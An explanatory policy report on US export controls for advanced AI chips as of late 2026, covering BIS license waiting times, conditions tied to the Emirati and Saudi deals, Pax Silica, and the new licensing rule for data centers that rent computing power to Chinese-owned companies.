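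The idea behind GAIN has won support even without the bill. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent millions lobbying against a bill to that effect. Huang's statement matters to buyers in Tokyo or Warsaw because the largest seller now publicly accepts this order of priority, whether or not any law requires it.

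### Measured waiting times

In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications for goods of all kinds. It approved 85% of them and took an average of 38 days per application, according to the latest annual report available to Bloomberg in April 2026. That average is just under the 39 days that the procedure allows for the first two steps, so most applications probably never reached a committee. The other 15% includes applications that BIS returned without a decision as well as refusals.

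The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, calculated that license applications for its members' exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. That is twice the 2023 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2023 figure covers all industries and destinations. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips going to allied countries need licenses only if they could be used in missiles or if the user is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day average comes from unusually difficult cases.

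Transport Topics reports that officers were told to suspend all license processing soon after the administration took office, and that the pause was still in effect in March 2025. The 76-day average may therefore reflect that pause more than how fast BIS works now.

Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of licenses BIS processed fell by about 25% in 2025. A person familiar with the bureau's operations attributed this partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. Those two factors would be enough to produce the whole drop, since the shutdown effectively shortened the year by 12%, and 15% fewer applications over that shorter year gives a fall of about 25%. But the shutdown began in October, so it can't explain the long waits in the first half of the year.

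Staff losses are a more lasting problem. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and handles applications, had left. They included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Several people said the office that worked with allies on export controls was vacant. This matters for applicants from Thailand and Malaysia because officials are supposed to judge how well those two governments cooperate with BIS, and the staff who knew them best may have left.

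Bloomberg's sources said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word as well. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR report from August, cites three current or former employees as saying that Kessler personally screens all applications. BIS handles more than a hundred a day. At five minutes each, a hundred would take him over eight hours, so if he does screen them all, he must either do it very quickly or create a queue.

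Under Secretary Kessler's involvement also weakens the appeal procedure, because exporters appeal refusals to him and he may have blocked the license himself. Bloomberg's sources said he tells companies that complain about delays to call him. That may help Nvidia, but a server maker with one customer in Bangkok is less likely to reach him.

The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. The person familiar with operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and called the account of Lutnick's role false. Kessler reportedly told staff in February that there was no pause and that issuance had not changed, though the same person disputed accounts of that meeting. Nearly everyone on both sides is anonymous, so the staffing figures, which Bloomberg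 checked against public profiles and government data, are stronger evidence than the claims about who is delaying which application.

The evidence since April is patchy. In August, the US-China Business Council, a trade group, surveyed 31 US companies selling to China. WXXI News reports that 95% said they faced license delays, and the council's head, Sean Stein, said that some cases had waited more than a year. Fewer than 31 companies probably answered that question, since no whole number of companies is 95% of 31. The companies sell products ranging from medicines to machinery, and delays on sales to China may have little to do with how BIS treats a buyer in São Paulo. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January, blames the delays on turnover and on leaders who are unsure whether to promote sales to China or restrict them.

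BIS has since published its annual report for fiscal 2025. Mondaq notes that the agency granted only 16 new licenses to companies on the Entity List, its main blacklist, in the last three quarters of 2025. That shows how hard it is to get approval for a blacklisted customer, but not how an application for an ordinary data center would fare.

BIS may get more staff. The person familiar with operations told Bloomberg that the agency aimed to add 100 people by July 2026, although most of the new money for fiscal 2026 was for enforcement. The 2027 budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, and would also pay for engineers and technical experts in the licensing unit. Those engineers could help with complex data center applications, but Congress must first fund the posts and BIS must then fill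 them.

The November 2026 rule adds to the same unit's workload. Applications for the newly listed countries started only on 19 November, so none reaches the 90-day limit before 17 February 2027. Data centers that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must also have a license by that day if they want to continue. According to Morrison Foerster, they must obtain the license within 90 days, not just apply for it. An operator who applied on the first day would have no time to spare if BIS took the full time the law allows.

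### Ways to avoid applying for every order

BIS can spare buyers these waits mainly through license exceptions, which cover any sale that meets certain conditions, and validated end-user authorizations (VEUs), which cover buyers it has vetted in advance.

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a validated end user (VEU) authorization for data centers. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) states that the purpose was to make exports to vetted data centers "quick and reliable". The authorization was attractive because an operator could have its security and customers vetted before ordering chips. An operator that needs a separate license has to choose its chips, and often sign a contract, before it knows whether it can receive them.

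The November 2026 rule abolished this authorization. It also removed two exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight identifies them as Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for close allies, and Low Processing Performance, for small orders. The table lists the main alternatives to an individual application as of December 2026.

| Route | Who could use it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for close allies | Buyers in the 18 top-tier countries of the AI Diffusion Rule | Removed, but the destination no longer requires a license |
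| Exception for small orders | Buyers of up to 26.9 million TPP a year | Removed |
| Data center VEU | Data centers that BIS had vetted | Removed |
| Exception for advanced compute manufacturing | Companies that make or develop products with the chips, not data centers that run them | Kept |
| Exemption for US-owned recipients | US companies and their subsidiaries in the five newly listed countries | In force, with monthly reports |
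| Exemption for approved recipients | Government agencies and listed companies in the Emirates | In force |

Now that the small-order exception is gone, a supplier has to apply for a license even to sell a single eight-chip server to a buyer such as a Thai university. The officials who review that application also review those for the largest data centers in Malaysia.

Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) describes an older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which BIS introduced in April 2024 alongside the existing Notified Advanced Computing. Both were mainly used for less powerful chips and for products like gaming cards, so they don't help a buyer of top data center chips.

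Prior approval never guaranteed lasting access. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the VEU status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice. Both companies are from South Korea, a close US ally, and had relied on the status to bring in US equipment without separate licenses. A data center operator with VEU status could have lost it in the same way.

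Still, a buyer with a VEU could plan several deliveries around one approval. A Thai-owned data center in Thailand can now get its own top chips only with an individual license. If it can't wait for one, it can rent computing power from a US-owned data center in Bangkok, whose supplier only has to file reports.

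## What Washington asks for in return for approval

Officials can refuse a license for many reasons and don't have to explain a refusal in public, which gives them a lot to bargain with. A buyer that needs chips tries to find out what would get it a yes. Its government often joins the talks, because only a government can offer some of what Washington wants. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering an application, so the buyer's side gives something else:

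- Security measures, such as guarding the site, screening customers and reporting to BIS.
- Distance from China, which can mean removing Huawei equipment, selling stakes in Chinese companies or turning away Chinese customers.
- Investment in the United States, above all in data centers.
- Political alignment, which has ranged from help in a war to a promise of light AI regulation.

BIS can write security measures and limits on Chinese customers into the license, and a company that breaks a license condition breaks US law. Promises of investment and alignment usually appear in separate agreements between governments. No court will enforce these promises, but a buyer who will need another license next year has good reason to keep them.

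### The Emirati and Saudi deals

The United Arab Emirates pledged in March 2025, before it had a chip deal, to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) describes this as a ten-year commitment on top of about $1 trillion already invested.

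Two months later, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the campus at full capacity would use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. According to the White House, the UAE also committed to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

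Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion on the same trip and raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion in November. Its Public Investment Fund had launched an AI company, Humain, just before the trip. Nvidia planned to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000 from its Blackwell generation, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

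The first licenses for G42 and Humain came six months after these announcements, following negotiations partly about China. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report, says some security officials in the administration worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing. BIS approved US companies first, giving Microsoft and Oracle permission for projects in the UAE while G42 was still waiting. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions".

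On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. In return, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later mentioned safeguards against diversion and unauthorized remote access, according to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, an Italian report on a Bloomberg interview. Khaleej Times says the US and the UAE jointly oversee the safeguards under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment.

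The promises about China are better documented. G42 promised to divest from Huawei and told US lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment, which cleared the way for Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in 2024. Humain publicly vowed not to buy from Huawei. These promises bind the two companies but not their countries. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) notes that the Emirati state funds Adia and Mubadala still invest in China and that Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

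As for investment, Peng said that G42 would "continue to match in the US" whatever it built in the UAE. Its cloud subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis. Humain's latest order allows 14 megawatts for 6,000 chips similar to GB300s, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, Core42's 80 megawatts would power roughly 35,000 GB300s, so G42 may well be keeping its promise for the chips licensed in 2025. Matching the whole Abu Dhabi campus would take 5 gigawatts in the United States.

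### Planned, licensed and delivered

| | Announced or reported plans | Licensed | Known deliveries by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus; reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year, of which 100,000 for G42 | G42: up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents; since July 2026 no license needed, until 6 April 2027 | First shipment announced on 8 May 2026, number not published |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain: 18,000 chips at first, hundreds of thousands over five years; in November 2025, up to 600,000 over three years, some of them in the US | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | First shipment before the end of 2025; Nvidia and AMD systems in service by September 2026, numbers not published |

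The licenses were small compared with the plans. Humain's license covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips the company said it would buy, although it needs no export license for those it installs in the United States. In Abu Dhabi, 35,000 GB300s would use about 80 of the campus's first 200 megawatts.

Humain's first Nvidia chips arrived within weeks of the approval, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, an Arabic business report. The UAE's ambassador in Washington didn't announce the first delivery to his country until 8 May 2026, almost six months after the same approval and later than Peng had predicted in January. Licensing therefore can't explain the whole delay in Abu Dhabi. In May the ambassador said the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", but nobody has published a count of the chips there.

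Humain's installations are easier to trace. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems that government and business customers already use, and a separate installation with AMD chips. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more chips. About 6,000 were due from the last quarter of 2026. The other 21,000 are Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, planned from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. Most of the Vera Rubin chips are for a US customer not named in The National's report.

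The 2025 approval covered the chips that Luma AI, a video company and customer of Humain, needed within weeks. Luma's chief executive said that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone", according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. But Semafor also reports that Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, more than eleven times what its license allowed.

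### The July 2026 exemption and its deadline

The UAE then moved ahead of Saudi Arabia. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia holds a license that "may be ephemeral" and that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE has a status written into the regulations.

BIS explained why it was giving the UAE easier access to chips in its July rule in the Federal Register. It praised the UAE's export controls and noted that a US export control officer works there. It also cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and said the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, part of the US war against Iran. BIS added that it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

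Even this status seems to come with a condition. G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it. Export control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause. The rule doesn't define "U.S. companies", so registering in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

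EnterpriseAM suggests the clause might be a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, or a way to keep something to negotiate over, including the $1.4 trillion pledge. It also suggests the clause might reflect the administration's interest in taking stakes in important companies, as with Intel. These aims are compatible, and a vague clause serves all three.

G42 would lose part of its business if it became a US company. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, meaning computing power that stays under the customer's own legal control. US law enforcement with a warrant can demand data from a US company wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that a change of nationality would "fatally compromise the core pitch". Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status instead of restructuring.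 Abu Dhabi has some leverage because Microsoft is a shareholder in G42 and Emirati money helps finance the US AI companies.

### An investment clause for allies

In March 2026 the administration considered asking the same of countries with far lower diversion risk. Its draft worldwide rule, which it soon withdrew, set conditions for the largest class of orders, 200,000 chips or more. Officials considered requiring foreign countries to invest in US data centers *or* give security guarantees, according to *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report based on a document the agency had seen.

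According to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient would also have had to make a "matching investment" in US AI. Reuters joined the two terms with "or", which would have let Japan give guarantees without investing. Reuters' milder version is more likely because Reuters saw a document, while Fudan relied on press reports, though the terms may have changed between drafts. Neither account gives the amount a buyer would have had to invest.

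The clause would have affected only the very largest projects, since 200,000 GB300s need about 470 megawatts at 2.3 kilowatts per chip. Fudan names one such project, the British company Nscale's plan to provide Microsoft with 200,000 GB300s. A university or an ordinary national computing center would have been far below the threshold, but governments that want a leading domestic AI company are planning for sites of this size.

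The administration quickly distanced itself from the draft. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's position. The Commerce Department said that any new rules would not resemble the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, although people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also looked quite burdensome.

### The American AI Exports Program

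Washington also uses incentives. An executive order of 23 July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the layers each package must include: chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as education or health care. Kenya's health ministry, for instance, could in principle buy servers, a model and hospital software from one group of companies.

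Those groups, called consortia, apply to the Commerce Department, which consults other departments before choosing. A package has to serve US interests and contain enough US content, which the department presumes it does if at least 51% of the hardware's value is US-origin content. Foreign companies can join unless they are based in, or controlled from, a country of concern, currently China. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) distinguishes "pre-set" consortia, which keep a complete package on offer, from "on-demand" ones, which form for a particular deal and need to cover only the layers it requires.

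Members get help from US diplomats, preferred access to federal credit and priority in license reviews. The priority should shorten the wait, but it doesn't guarantee a license or change the criteria. If a selected consortium sells servers to a Malaysian company, officials may take up the application sooner, but they weigh the same factors as for anyone else. German buyers don't benefit from the priority because they need no license. Since the licensing staff has shrunk, giving members priority may well lengthen the wait for sellers outside the program.

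The department has chosen 33 consortia, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), which uses the program's new name. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that 19 companies lead them. The selection became public only in mid-November 2026, and no sale through the program is publicly known as of December.

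Even later sales will be hard to credit to the AI exports program, since companies such as Microsoft were selling cloud services abroad long before it existed. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could become a way to approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. The better test will be whether the program wins customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese systems.

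### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar and the UAE signed later. News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) reports that India became the tenth signatory on 20 February 2026.

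In June, ten more signed within a week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members at that point: the ten that had signed by February, plus Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden.

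The sentence closest to a promise of supply is in the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which says the signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements". This commits them only to try. The declaration sets no quantity or deadline, doesn't define a trusted partner, and doesn't mention export licenses. If BIS refused a license, the buyer could not point to any clause that the United States had broken.

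Members also endorse political positions. India and the United States jointly committed to "pro-innovation" regulation. In June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration favoring growth-friendly policies over strict AI rules. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". No published BIS rule makes either signature a factor in licensing, so any advantage to an applicant would be informal.

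The EU sought a firmer commitment. The Commission told member states that it was joining on the understanding that the EU–US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced chips. It would ask Washington to confirm access "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. That is a generous reading of the joint statement, in which the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips and the United States said only that it would try to facilitate the exports once the EU had suitable security requirements in place.

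The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June. Its notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), mentions no US confirmation. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had supported joining, while France and others asked whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls. The Commission answered that the declaration is not legally binding. This protects the EU's autonomy, but it also means the declaration does not oblige Washington to supply the EU with chips.

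On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The EU did not sign. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the declaration in full. It defines the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that AI supply chains depend on, and its central commitment is that safeguarding them "is a shared endeavor". The signatories also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chain cooperation. The preamble recognizes the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the text contains no guarantee of supply.

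Pax Silica membership and export licensing are evidently decided separately. On the day that Singapore, a founding member, signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI technology, BIS announced its new license rule and Singapore was placed on the US list of diversion risks. Qatar and the UAE also signed, and their companies generally need licenses too.

### Protection or a price

US officials defend the conditions mainly on security grounds. The Commerce Department tied the Gulf approvals to security and reporting requirements, and Helberg has said that the Pax Silica partners accept a shared responsibility for protecting the technology, as Business Today reports. On this view, a buyer that screens its customers and removes Huawei equipment is removing the reason for a refusal rather than giving Washington something in exchange for approval.

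Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, accepts that controls can prevent diversion. But he objected, as quoted by Fudan, that the March draft's worldwide licensing suggested a plan to use controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The objection is strongest against the investment clause, because a data center in Texas does nothing to keep chips in Osaka from reaching China.

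Matching investment can still be defended on security grounds. If every large foreign site comes with an equally large one in the United States, most of the world's computing power stays under US jurisdiction. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar aim and required large US operators to keep most of their chips in the United States and allied countries. Trump also appears to care about location, since in late November he threatened to tax US companies that build data centers overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. But this argument applies only to data centers, so it doesn't explain why BIS, in the July rule, also counted Emirati investment in aviation and metals in the UAE's favor.

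Nobody has published a rate for exchanging investment pledges for chips, so "price" is still not quite the right word. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion and Saudi Arabia less, yet each received 35,000 chips on the same day. The later gap between them followed a war as well as a pledge, and BIS didn't say how much each counted. This is arguably worse for other buyers than a price list, since they can't tell how large a pledge would be enough.

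Secrecy also makes it easier to suspect private deals. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million transaction. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether this influenced the chip approvals, though EnterpriseAM reports no evidence that it did. Democrats said before the midterm elections that they would investigate if they won Congress. They take control in January 2027, three months before G42's exemption expires.

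## Controls that continue after the chips are delivered

A company that owns an AI chip may still need a US license to resell it or change its use. The EAR also forbid anyone to use, finance or service an item they know was exported illegally. A Dutch operator that buys second-hand servers and later learns that the dealer smuggled them can't lawfully keep running them.

Since November 2026, the limits have also applied to the chip owner's customers. Through remote access, customers can rent a data center's chips and run programs on them over the internet while the chips stay in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent them elsewhere, and data centers opened in Southeast Asia to serve them.

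### How the data center control works

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license for some deliveries of AI chips anywhere outside the United States. It applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips knowing that they will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Buyers in Germany and Japan therefore have to check this rule too, even though they need no license because of their location.

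WilmerHale points out that the rule makes no exception for US owners. Microsoft can bring servers into Malaysia without a license if its supplier files reports, but it needs a license if the data center provides Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold. The rule does not cover data centers on US soil, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Under section 744.24 alone, a Chinese company could therefore rent 800 H100s more easily in Virginia than in Frankfurt.

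The threshold is based on the computing power available to the Chinese companies, regardless of the data center's size. They reach it with 758 H100s, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, or four of its 72-chip GB300 racks.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which use a network to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's workloads across them. Large cloud companies often link their data centers this way. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

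The words "to or for" extend the rule to indirect service. Holland & Knight explains that the rule can cover a customer with no Chinese owner if that customer trains AI models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or supplies models to one. If a Japanese startup rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data center is above the threshold. Read literally, the rule might also cover a French developer that trains a model for general use and later sells it to a Chinese company. A data center operator is unlikely to know about every such sale.

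### What the supplier has to find out

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable. BIS also expects suppliers to investigate. A server maker must get information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must be able to show BIS this information.

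If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships. This also affects data centers with no Chinese customers. An operator that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to choose between keeping that promise and receiving its next delivery.

A supplier that ships chips without a license must also notify the recipient that any later restricted use above the threshold will need a license, and that whoever puts the chips to that use must get it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a license.

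No license exceptions are available under section 744.24, and officials review applications case by case. The one exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An online shop's product suggestions qualify if BIS receives a report, but the system must do nothing else. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that any system that generates new text, images or software falls outside the definition, even if it also makes recommendations. A Chinese shopping app that adds a chatbot to its recommendation system could therefore lose the exemption.

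### An example in Frankfurt

Suppose a German company owns a data center in Frankfurt with 5,000 H100s, all of which it imported lawfully without a license. It rents 700 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP

This is below the threshold, so the operator needs no license under section 744.24. The customer then asks for another hundred chips:

800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

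The operator now has to get a license before it provides the extra chips, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move. According to Greenberg Traurig, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must apply, even if it had no role in the original shipment. The supplier doesn't have to apply for the chips it has already delivered.

| What the operator does | Computing power for the Chinese-owned customer | License needed? | Who applies |
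|---|---|---|---|
| Rents out 700 installed H100s | 11,082,400 TPP | No | |
| Raises this to 800 | 12,665,600 TPP | Yes | Operator |
| Rents out 700 in Frankfurt and 100 at a linked site in Amsterdam | 12,665,600 TPP | Yes | Operator |
| Orders 1,000 more chips while renting out 800 | 12,665,600 TPP | Yes, for the new delivery | Supplier |
| Rents out 800 only for an online shop's product suggestions | 12,665,600 TPP | No, if BIS gets a report | |

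The order for 1,000 more chips needs a license even if they are all for German customers. The rule, as quoted by National Law Review, applies to chips going to a data center that "is providing or will provide" computing power above the threshold, whoever uses the new chips. One Chinese customer with 16% of a data center's capacity can therefore be enough to require a license for every future delivery of AI chips to that data center.

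A supplier can need a license even when a customer's remote use stays below 12,000,000 TPP. BIS says a 2023 control already covers chips for a data center if a company with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing power. If the Frankfurt site had only 1,000 H100s, a Chinese-owned customer using 700 of them would be using 70%. On BIS's reading, the supplier would have needed a license to deliver chips for that arrangement, even though the customer's 700 are below the new threshold.

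### The 90 days for existing operators

The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. A data center that first crossed the threshold on 1 December 2026 gets no such period. Some press reports gave a later effective date for the rule itself. For example, Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that it would take effect 90 days after publication, but that period applies only to the existing suppliers.

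It is less clear what happens to an existing operator that continues without a license. Under the rule, it will "face future export restrictions", which suggests problems with its next order but not necessarily a penalty for serving its current customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the license would exempt the operator from.

Applying may also be risky. If a Chinese company uses 60% of a data center, the applicant will be telling BIS about an arrangement that BIS considers to have been illegal since 2023.

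### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power, as cloud companies do, was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its reason, as WilmerHale quotes it, was that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

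The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now calls the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies with a Chinese parent already need a license to buy AI chips, and renting gives them the same computing power. BIS argues that these companies could use that power to train models that help develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation.

Covering rentals makes sense as policy, since 800 rented chips can train a model as well as 800 purchased ones, but that doesn't settle whether Congress gave BIS power over rentals. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports for particular uses, so the requirement looks easier to defend at the time of delivery, when a supplier is shipping a controlled item and knows what it is for. The requirement is more doubtful when an operator changes customers years later and no item is shipped.

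BIS itself seems to have doubted its power to control remote use of technologies such as AI chips. WilmerHale reports that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that power, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it will lapse unless it is enacted before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. BIS's support doesn't prove that it lacks the power, since an agency can support a bill merely to remove uncertainty, but it does give an operator who challenges the rule a good argument.

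Congress may also strengthen BIS's position through the AI Overwatch Act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the act is one of the three chip bills in the pending defense package, and the White House added provisions to it on Chinese access through overseas data centers.

The lawyers also object to BIS applying its current reading of the 2023 control to past conduct. BIS advises companies that broke the control under that reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centers "contestable". The 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing power, and BIS's older guidance said that providing it was not subject to the EAR. An operator that relied on that guidance has a reasonable defense, but it may still prefer to settle if it needs more chips from the United States.

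### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, is the best-known example of the business the new rule is meant to stop. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to Bloomberg's review of trade records. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* recounts that it rented much of this equipment to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Even at $100,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network, $4.6 billion would buy 46,000 chips. If they were only H100s, they would amount to about 60 times the threshold.

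Most lawyers and companies thought such rentals were legal until November 2026. Smuggling chips into China was illegal all along, and US investigators suspect Megaspeed may have done that too. They began looking into the company in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang.

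The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. US officials have alleged to the New York Times and the Financial Times that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. No court has found this, and the Chinese government calls the allegations unfounded.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, several affiliates and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions to the Entity List. They now need a license for any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion but did not say that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

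Under the November rule, Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to ask who its customers were, and finding Alibaba among them would have led to a license application. The rule would be less effective against a company willing to smuggle, since such a company could also falsify its customer records. BIS would still need inspectors and help from the local government.

That help has caused friction. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, according to Garekar. In response to the listing, Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

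### Tracking where the chips are

Officials can inspect only a few data centers, so some members of Congress want the chips themselves to be used to help verify their location. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Frankfurt within 5 milliseconds, round trip, it can't be more than 500 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 9,000 kilometers from Frankfurt, would take at least 90 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a different chip could reply in its place.

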